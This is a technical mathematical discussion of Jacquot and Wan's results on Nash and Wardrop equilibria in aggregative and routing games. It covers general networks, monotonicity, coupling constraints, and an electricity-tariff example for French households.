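At the end of the paper, Jacquot and Wan suggest extending their results to nonparallel networks or to general aggregative games. In that case, they write, "the separable costs structure is lost and the extension is therefore not trivial". This is right for general aggregative games, but for nonparallel networks it depends on how one writes down the users' actions.

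If an action is a list of route flows, separability is indeed lost, because two routes that share a link affect each other's costs. But an action can also be a list of link loads. Suppose user $\theta$ sends an amount $h_r$ along each route $r$, and let $x_{\theta,a}$ be the sum of $h_r$ over the routes that contain link $a$. The user's total travel cost is then

$$\sum_r h_r \sum_{a\in r} c_a(X_a) = \sum_a x_{\theta,a}\,c_a(X_a),$$

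which is exactly the cost in Jacquot and Wan's model. The shape of the network now appears only in the feasible set $\mathcal X_\theta$, which contains the link loads that the user can produce by some division over routes. And the model allows any convex feasible set. The condition that the amounts on all links add up to the user's demand, which is what makes a network parallel, occurs in the paper's examples but not in its definitions or its theorems.

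Jacquot and Wan do not make this argument, so it is worth checking against each assumption of the first theorem. Suppose that no user's demand exceeds $E$ and that every route is loop-free with at most $\ell$ links.

| Assumption | On a general network with separable link costs |
| --- | --- |
| Link costs are convex, with slopes between $c_0$ and $C$ | It concerns one link at a time, so the shape of the network does not matter. |
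| Feasible sets are convex, closed and bounded | Each set consists of the weighted averages of finitely many points, one for each route. |
| One $R$ covers all users | $R = E\sqrt{\ell}$ is enough, since sending everything along one route gives a list of length at most $E\sqrt{\ell}$. |
| Feasible sets vary measurably with $\theta$ | They do if users' demands, origins and destinations do. |
| $\delta$ shrinks to zero | Group only users with the same origin and destination. Then $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{\ell}$ times the largest difference in demand within a group. |
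| $\mu$ shrinks to zero | Large groups can be divided further. |

The proof compares bills at given link costs, moves to nearby feasible points and uses the slopes of the link costs. None of these steps requires a link to be a complete route, so the first theorem appears to hold, with the same bound, on any network with finitely many origin–destination pairs and separable link costs.

Braess's network provides a check. Let $n$ identical players share the demand of 6, with the link from $b$ to $c$ open. Setting a player's marginal cost equal on all the routes it uses gives the load on the new link:

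| Players | Load on the new link |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.94 |
| Continuum | 2 |

One or two players would leave the harmful link empty. As the number of players grows, the load on that link approaches the Wardrop load of 2, even though every route shares links with another.

Other results suggest the same. *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* already proved a theorem for general networks, and the version Cominetti presents covers them too. That version needs no positive minimum slope, so it applies to the Bureau of Public Roads formula, but it gives no rate of convergence for splittable players. On general networks, the 2018 theorem would add an explicit bound and allow each user to have their own limits on what they can send over each link.

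The translation also helps with a question that Jacquot and Wan left open, whether their finite game can have several Nash equilibria. If its feasible sets can describe flows on any network, then examples of multiple equilibria on general networks may apply. Richman and Shimkin's example does not, because its delays differ between players. But the examples that Bhaskar and colleagues found in 2009 are instances of the "parallel" game, provided their link costs are differentiable, convex and increasing, and they show that it can have several equilibria.

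### Where routes and interactions still matter

The loads can converge even when the route flows do not. Different route flows can produce the same loads, for example when two pairs of parallel links are joined end to end, and a sequence of Nash equilibria can then keep switching between those flows. Cominetti's theorem guarantees only that every limit point of the route flows is a Wardrop equilibrium.

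The second theorem carries over to general networks if each user's utility is a strongly concave function of link loads, such as a penalty for departing from the loads of a familiar route, but not if users care about the routes themselves. On the two joined pairs of links, for example, a driver might dislike changing sides at the midpoint. Splitting evenly between the two routes that stay on one side puts the same load on every link as splitting evenly between the two that cross over, so any function of link loads has the same value for both. The driver's utility therefore has to depend on route flows. The actions in the game must then be route flows too, and their costs are coupled.

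Costs that interact between links are a problem even on a parallel network. A player who adds traffic to link $a$ then changes its own costs on other links as well, and the term $\hat x_{i,a}c_a'$ becomes

$$\sum_b \hat x_{i,b}\,\frac{\partial c_b}{\partial X_a}.$$

This sum still vanishes as the players shrink, provided the slopes are bounded. The last step of the proof is harder, because positive slopes on the individual links are no longer enough to make the costs strongly monotone. The step still works for the ring with costs $2x_i + x_{i+1}$, which are strongly monotone as a whole. It fails for the two links with costs $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2$, which have three Wardrop equilibria, so the finite games have no single set of loads to approach. Jacquot and Wan (2019), in *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types*, therefore replace separability with monotonicity.

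## From 2018: general aggregative games with infinitely many types of player

The April 2018 theorems for parallel links require each link's cost to depend only on that link's load. Two months later, Jacquot and Wan's *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) replaced this requirement with monotonicity. A player's cost can then be any convex function of the player's own action and can depend on the totals on all links. The paper also allows limits on the totals, such as the capacity of a power grid. Their 2019 paper on infinitely many types has the same scope but approximates the continuum differently.

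The 2019 paper starts with a French electricity operator that wants to set peak and off-peak tariffs. The operator cannot find out how much consumption each of thirty million households could shift between the two periods, but it may know how that amount is distributed. Jacquot and Wan order the households from least to most flexible, so that a share $\theta$ of households can shift no more than player $\theta$ can. If the distribution is continuous, no two players have the same type.

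### An infinite-dimensional variational inequality

Player $\theta$ chooses an action $x_\theta$ from a convex, closed set $\mathcal X_\theta$. The total is $X = \int_0^1 x_\theta\,d\theta$, and the player's cost is $f_\theta(x_\theta, X)$, which is convex in $x_\theta$. Write

$$g_\theta(x) = \nabla_1 f_\theta(x_\theta, X)$$

for the slopes of this cost with respect to the player's own action while the total stays fixed. No action is longer than $R$, no list of slopes is longer than $L$, and the slopes vary continuously with the total.

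A profile $x^*$, meaning a list of everyone's actions, is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

$$\int_0^1 g_\theta(x^*)\cdot(x_\theta - x^*_\theta)\,d\theta \ge 0 \quad\text{for every feasible profile } x .$$

If almost every player is playing a best action, the integrand is nonnegative for almost every $\theta$, because no feasible move from the minimum of a convex cost can lower it. Conversely, suppose a set of players of positive size could do better. Let them switch to their best actions while everyone else stays put. By convexity, the slopes times the move are at most the change in cost, which is negative for each of these players. The integral is then negative, so the inequality fails. A selection theorem guarantees that the best actions can be chosen so that the resulting profile has a well-defined total.

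The unknown here is a function of $\theta$. Similar inequalities arise when traffic varies over time, because the unknown is then the flow into each route at every moment. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022) uses them for models where travellers can also choose when to leave.

An equilibrium exists by Rath's theorem, which needs neither convex costs nor monotonicity. Monotonicity becomes important for uniqueness and for computing the equilibrium.

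### Five kinds of monotonicity

For two profiles $x$ and $y$ with totals $X$ and $Y$, let

$$S(x,y) = \int_0^1 \big(g_\theta(x) - g_\theta(y)\big)\cdot(x_\theta - y_\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Jacquot and Wan distinguish five conditions on this number:

| The game is | if | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| monotone | $S \ge 0$ | an equilibrium exists even with a limit on the total |
| strictly monotone | also $S = 0$ only when almost everyone's action is the same in both profiles | there is at most one equilibrium |
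| aggregatively strictly monotone | also $S = 0$ only when $X = Y$ | all equilibria have the same total |
| strongly monotone | $S \ge \alpha\int\lVert x_\theta - y_\theta\rVert^2 d\theta$ for some $\alpha > 0$ | individual choices in approximating games converge |
| aggregatively strongly monotone | $S \ge \beta\,\lVert X - Y\rVert^2$ for some $\beta > 0$ | totals in approximating games converge |

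The uniqueness results follow from the usual argument. If $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria, adding their variational inequalities gives $S(x,y) \le 0$, so in a monotone game $S$ must be zero.

Unique totals also give unique individual choices if every player's cost is strictly convex in their own action, because each player then has only one best action at a given total. Jacquot and Wan state this only for games without a limit on the total, but it also holds with one. When the totals are equal, $S$ compares slopes of the same strictly convex functions, so it can be zero only if almost everyone's actions are equal.

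### When everyone faces the same price

In most applications the cost has the form

$$f_\theta(x_\theta, X) = x_\theta\cdot c(X) - u_\theta(x_\theta),$$

where $c(X)$ lists the price of each link and $u_\theta$ is a concave utility. In a market with several producers, $-c$ is the selling price and $-u_\theta$ is the cost of production. Such a game is monotone whenever $c$ is monotone, whether or not costs are separable. The slopes of the cost are $c(X) - \nabla u_\theta(x_\theta)$. Since the prices are the same for everyone, they can be taken out of the integral:

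$$S(x,y) = \big(c(X)-c(Y)\big)\cdot(X-Y) \;-\; \int_0^1 \big(\nabla u_\theta(x_\theta) - \nabla u_\theta(y_\theta)\big)\cdot(x_\theta-y_\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The first term is nonnegative because $c$ is monotone. The integral is at most zero because the utilities are concave, so subtracting it leaves $S$ nonnegative.

The same formula gives the other four conditions. If $c$ is strictly or strongly monotone, the game is respectively strictly or strongly monotone in the totals. If the utilities are strictly concave, or strongly concave with one constant for all players, the game is respectively strictly or strongly monotone in individual choices. For example, the ring of three links with costs $2x_i + x_{i+1}$ has no potential, but these costs are strongly monotone with constant 3/2, so the equilibrium totals are unique for any population with concave utilities.

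Separable costs are strictly monotone if each link's cost is strictly increasing. Jacquot and Wan state that they are then strongly monotone, but this condition does not guarantee that. For example, the Bureau of Public Roads formula has zero slope on an empty link, so no $\beta > 0$ works for all loads. The totals are still unique, but the convergence theorem does not apply.

Monotone prices are sufficient but not necessary, because curved utilities can compensate for prices that fall with use. Suppose each person chooses how much to use a messaging service, from 0 to 1, and an amount $x$ costs $\tfrac12x^2 - kxX$ when average use is $X$. The service is more worthwhile the more other people use it. Then

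$$S(x,y) = \int_0^1 (x_\theta-y_\theta)^2\,d\theta - k\,(X-Y)^2,$$

and the outcome depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Monotonicity | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | strong, with $\alpha = 1/2$ | nobody uses the service |
| 1 | monotone only | everyone uses it equally, at any level |
| 2 | none | nobody uses it, or everyone uses it fully |

### Users who weigh the price differently

The proof breaks down if users attach different weights to the price. Suppose there is one link with price $X$. Half the users count the price once, and the other half count it three times. Let each user in the half with weight 1 increase their action by 2, and each user in the half with weight 3 reduce theirs by 1. The total rises by 1/2, and so does the price. This gives

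$$S = \tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 2 \;+\; \tfrac12\cdot 3\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-1) = -\tfrac14 .$$

The total has gone up, but the total weighted by how much people care about the price has gone down.

Dividing each user's cost by their weight fixes this, as rescaling did for cars and trucks. The equilibria stay the same, and the rescaled game is monotone.

Rescaling does not always work if users weigh links differently. Suppose half the users weigh link 1 by 1 and link 2 by 3, the other half do the opposite, and everyone can also stay at home at a constant cost. Multiply the costs of the two halves by $m$ and $n$. For moves between link 1 and home, $S$ has the sign of

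$$(v+w)(mv + 3nw),$$

where $v$ and $w$ are the changes in the two halves' loads. This is nonnegative for all $v$ and $w$ only if $m = 3n$. Moves between link 2 and home require $n = 3m$, and no positive multipliers satisfy both.

Equilibrium costs may still be unique, as *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* proved for parallel links without using a variational inequality.

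### A continuous range of values of time

Drivers' weights often differ because they value time differently. *Cost versus time equilibrium over a network* (1993) replaced the usual single value of time with a continuous distribution. As Jacquot and Wan describe Marcotte and Zhu's *Equilibria with infinitely many differentiated classes of customers* (1997), the customers differ in one parameter that enters their costs linearly, and an infinite-dimensional variational inequality characterises the equilibrium. Jacquot and Wan's model also lets feasible sets differ between players and allows any convex costs.

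When roads have tolls, whether the game is monotone depends on whether costs are measured in money or in hours. Drivers weigh the same travel times differently when costs are in money, so the game may not be monotone. If costs are measured in hours, as in the parallel-link model, travel times count equally for everyone and the toll is a private cost, so the game is monotone whenever the travel times are.

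For example, suppose one road always takes an hour, and the other takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers on it. The second road has a toll of €10, and the value drivers place on an hour is spread evenly from €10 to €30. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road. The toll road saves half an hour, which is worth €10 to a driver who values an hour at €20, and the half of drivers who value an hour more highly take it. Although the model has infinitely many types, the indifferent driver's value of time determines the equilibrium.

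The even split also minimises total travel time. Marcotte and Zhu (2009) proved in general that optimal tolls exist when the value of time varies continuously. Their proof reduces the problem to finitely many unknowns, which also makes it simple to find the tolls that raise the least revenue.

### A limit that no single player can break

For games with finitely many players and a coupling constraint, Peng and colleagues define a *generalised Wardrop equilibrium*, in which players take the average as given but can choose only actions that the constraint leaves open to them.

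This definition does not work for a continuum. A single player has size zero and cannot change the total, so the player can take any action if the others respect the limit and no action if they exceed it. Suppose a link is full and has a lower cost than the alternatives. Any one user could switch to it without raising its load, so this would not be an equilibrium. But if everyone who wanted to switch did so, the load would exceed the limit.

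Jacquot and Wan therefore define equilibrium through collective changes. Let $A$ be a convex, closed set of permitted totals. It can include limits on the load in each hour and also on how fast the load changes from one hour to the next, which matters for power stations. A *variational Wardrop equilibrium* is a profile $x^*$ with total in $A$ such that

$$\int_0^1 g_\theta(x^*)\cdot(x_\theta - x^*_\theta)\,d\theta \ge 0$$

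for every feasible profile $x$ whose total is also in $A$.

The drawback is that some players may prefer another action. Jacquot and Wan acknowledge this in the 2018 paper, but justify the definition on the grounds that variational Nash equilibria of games with finitely many players converge to the variational Wardrop equilibrium as the players shrink. Those Nash equilibria are individually stable, because each player's action counts towards the constrained total.

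A common charge can also restore individual stability, as it did for the two firms with a capped link. If some feasible profile stays strictly below the cap, there is a charge per unit that, once added to the costs, makes almost every player's equilibrium action a best reply. The equilibrium under the cap is then an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium of the game with the charge.

Jacquot and Wan prove existence for monotone games, using a theorem about variational inequalities in infinite dimensions. Existence does not seem to require monotonicity. Each guess $Y$ at the total determines a set of profiles, those that minimise $\int f_\theta(x_\theta, Y)\,d\theta$ subject to the limit. The totals of these profiles form a convex, closed set of finite-dimensional vectors. If the guesses converge, any limit of the corresponding totals belongs to the set for the limiting guess. Kakutani's theorem then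 gives a guess that belongs to its own set of totals, and the optimality conditions for a minimising profile with that total are the variational inequality above.

### Why units matter under a shared limit

Dividing a user's cost by a positive number does not change the equilibria if there is no limit, but if there is one, it can change which equilibrium solves the variational inequality.

Suppose half the drivers are commuters and half are couriers. Both can take a link whose travel time in hours equals its load, but the authorities allow only half of all the traffic on it. The rest must take a detour:

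| | Commuters | Couriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time by the detour | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Time by the full link | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Time saved by the link | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Value of an hour | €10 | €30 |
| Value of the time saved | €10 | €15 |

If costs are measured in money, the couriers get the link because they save more money. A toll between €10 and €15 would produce this division. If costs are measured in hours, the commuters get the link because they save more time. The charge is then between half an hour and an hour, which could take the form of a wait in a queue.

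Changing the unit doesn't change any driver's preferences. But when one group of drivers gives up capacity and another takes it, the variational inequality compares their gains and losses, and the result depends on the unit. A modeller who rescales costs to make the game monotone must therefore check that the new unit fits the way the capacity is actually rationed.

### From infinitely many types to finitely many

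To compute the equilibrium, the 2019 paper keeps the continuum of players but reduces the number of types. It divides the players into groups and gives all members of group $i$ the same feasible set $\mathcal X_i$ and cost function $f_i$. It then looks for an equilibrium in which players of the same type choose the same action. With $I$ types and $T$ links, such an equilibrium has only $I \times T$ unknowns.

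We only need to test this equilibrium against profiles in which all members of a group take the same action. If the members deviated in different ways, their average action would be feasible, because the set of feasible actions is convex, and it would have the same effect on the bill.

In the April 2018 theorems, each group was a single player, whose own effect on the loads added an error. Here each member's effect on the loads remains negligible, so even a large group adds no error if its members are alike.

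Three numbers measure how far the approximating game is from the original:

- $\delta$ is the largest distance between a player's feasible set and the set for that player's group.
- $d$ is the largest difference between the slopes of a player's cost and those for the group.
- $D$ is the distance between the permitted totals in the two games.

If the original game is aggregatively strongly monotone, the approximate total $\hat X$ and the true total $X^*$ satisfy

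$$\lVert\hat X - X^*\rVert^2 \le \frac1\beta\Big((4L+1)\,K\max(D,\delta) + (2R+1)\,d\Big), \qquad K = \frac{R+1}{\rho}.$$

If the game is strongly monotone, the same expression with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ bounds $\int\lVert\hat x_\theta - x^*_\theta\rVert^2 d\theta$, so individual choices converge as well. (The printed formula has $M$, the 2018 paper's name for the largest length of an action, where the last $R$ should be.) The bound applies when $\delta$ and $D$ are below $\rho$, and the proof also requires $\delta \le 1$ and $d \le 1/2$. Without a shared limit, $K$ becomes 1/2 and $D$ becomes 0.

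In the 2018 paper, the corresponding theorem for finitely many players has $3L$ in place of $4L$ and $d + \lambda$ in place of $d$. The number $\lambda$ measures how much a player's own effect on the total changes the slopes of that player's cost.

### Room to move

The constant $\rho$ measures how much room the players and the shared limit leave. The proof uses a profile that is feasible in one game and close to the equilibrium of the other. Without a shared limit, each player can move to the nearest feasible action, but when there is one, these separate moves could push the total over it.

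Jacquot and Wan avoid this by using a profile $z$ in which every player is at least $3\rho$ from the boundary of their own options and the total is at least $3\rho$ from the boundary of the permitted totals. They move everyone a fraction $\max(D,\delta)/\rho$ of the way towards $z$. This creates enough room to allow for the differences between the games and moves the profile by at most $2K\max(D,\delta)$. If there is little room, $\rho$ is small and the bound is weak.

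For such a profile to exist, some feasible profile must keep almost every player at least a fixed distance $\eta > 0$ from the edge of their options. This interior-point assumption is strict because Jacquot and Wan measure the distance in the space that a player's options span. For example, if a household must use exactly $E$ units over two periods, its options form a line segment, which has no interior in the plane, so the assumption fails.

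Recording only peak consumption avoids this problem, since off-peak consumption is the remainder. The options are then the numbers from 0 to $E$, which have an interior. Households with almost nothing to shift would still have to be left out, because their values of $E$ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Strict monotonicity is not enough for the convergence proof, because a bounded sequence of profiles need not have a convergent subsequence. For instance, if we divide the players into $2^n$ equal intervals and send alternate intervals to two different links, the links carry equal loads for every $n$. But any two of these profiles differ in the choices of half the players, so no subsequence converges. Strong monotonicity avoids this problem by bounding the distance between profiles directly.

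### Tariffs with kinks

The price per unit of electricity often jumps when consumption passes a threshold. Suppose a household pays 10 cents per unit for its first 5 units and 20 cents for each further unit. Its bill has a kink at 5 units, where the slope rises from 10 to 20. If another unit is worth 15 cents to the household at that point, it will consume exactly 5 units.

At a kink, any slope between those on either side is a *subgradient*, the slope of a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. The 2018 paper and an appendix to the 2019 paper replace $g_\theta(x)$ with a subgradient. A profile is an equilibrium if some choice of subgradients, one for each player, satisfies the variational inequality. Jacquot and Wan also assume that this choice varies measurably from player to player. The convergence bounds stay the same.

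This extension covers rates that step up with a household's own consumption. It excludes rates that step down, because the bill would not be convex, and prices that jump when total consumption crosses a threshold, because costs must still vary continuously with the total.

### Thirty million households

In the 2019 paper's numerical example, flexible consumption is uniformly distributed across France's 30 million households from 0 to 20 kWh, so the average is 10 kWh and the total is 300 GWh. The price in each period is proportional to average consumption per household in that period, with a factor $a_O$ off-peak and a larger factor $a_P$ at peak times. Households care only about their bills.

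At equilibrium the two prices are equal, so a share $a_P/(a_O+a_P)$ of the energy goes to the off-peak period. Jacquot and Wan leave the factors as symbols. If $a_P$ is twice $a_O$, off-peak consumption is 200 GWh and peak consumption is 100 GWh.

Only these totals are unique. Every household could use two thirds of its energy off-peak, or the least flexible 58 per cent of households could use all their energy at peak times while the rest use all of theirs off-peak. The game is aggregatively strongly monotone but not strongly monotone.

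If the groups are equal and each is modelled by its midpoint household, the approximation gives exactly the right totals. To produce an error, Jacquot and Wan give every household the flexible consumption of the largest household in its group. With $I$ groups, both totals are then too high by a fraction $1/I$. For 100 groups and $a_P = 2a_O$, the error is about 2.2 GWh, while the theorem's bound is 85 GWh. The bound falls to 2.2 GWh only with 144,000 groups. As with the April theorems, the bound shrinks much more slowly than the error as the number of groups grows.

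The example does not yet include the coupling constraints mentioned in the abstract. To add one, suppose the grid can carry only 180 GWh off-peak. The variational Wardrop equilibrium then has 180 GWh off-peak and 120 GWh at peak, or 6 and 4 kWh per household. The off-peak price is $6a_O$ and the peak price is $8a_O$, so every household would rather use more off-peak. A surcharge of $2a_O$ on off-peak energy makes the prices equal again, and no household has a reason to change.

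### Beyond monotone games

Jacquot and Wan leave open whether similar convergence results hold without monotonicity. For costs of the form $x_\theta\cdot c(X)$ with no shared limit, part of the answer is straightforward. The total $\hat X$ in an approximating game satisfies

$$c(\hat X)\cdot(Y - \hat X) \ge 0$$

for every feasible total $Y$ in that game. Totals are finite-dimensional and bounded, so some subsequence of them converges. If $c$ is continuous and the feasible sets converge, the limit satisfies the same inequality in the original game and is therefore an equilibrium total. Without monotonicity there may be several such limits, as in the game with three equilibria, and there is no bound on the error.

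Some earlier work on finitely many types uses weaker conditions. Marcotte and Wynter (2004), in *A New Look at the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem*, found that problems with several kinds of vehicle are generally not monotone but can satisfy a weaker condition, *nested monotonicity*, when the vehicles' effects on one another form a hierarchy. Roughly, the condition requires that when one kind of vehicle settles into equilibrium for each division of the other kind's traffic, the remaining problem for the other kind is monotone. An algorithm can then solve for one kind at a time, and Marcotte and Wynter prove that theirs converges.

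This condition can fail too. The lecture slides *Multi-Class User Equilibrium* have an example with three equilibria, in which 16 cars and 4 trucks choose between two identical roads and the travel times are

$$t_{\text{car}} = 1.5\,x_{\text{car}} + 5\,x_{\text{truck}} + 30, \qquad t_{\text{truck}} = 1.3\,x_{\text{car}} + 2.6\,x_{\text{truck}} + 28 .$$

If traffic starts evenly split, each truck that switches roads causes about 3.3 cars to switch the other way. The road it joins then becomes quicker for trucks than the one it left, so more trucks follow. If each car delayed trucks by less than 0.78 instead of 1.3, the trucks' problem would be monotone once the cars had adjusted.

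*A Lemke-like algorithm for the Multiclass Network Equilibrium Problem* addresses another case with finitely many types, in which each type has its own affine cost on every link.

*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) studies finitely many players who guard against the possibility that the aggregate differs from its equilibrium value, but ignore their own effect on it. A robust Wardrop equilibrium exists under the same assumptions as an ordinary one. Such caution can lower costs. If users of the two links with costs 1 and $x$ prepare for a load 0.1 above the actual one, they stop joining the second link when its load reaches 0.9, and the average cost falls from 1 to 0.91.
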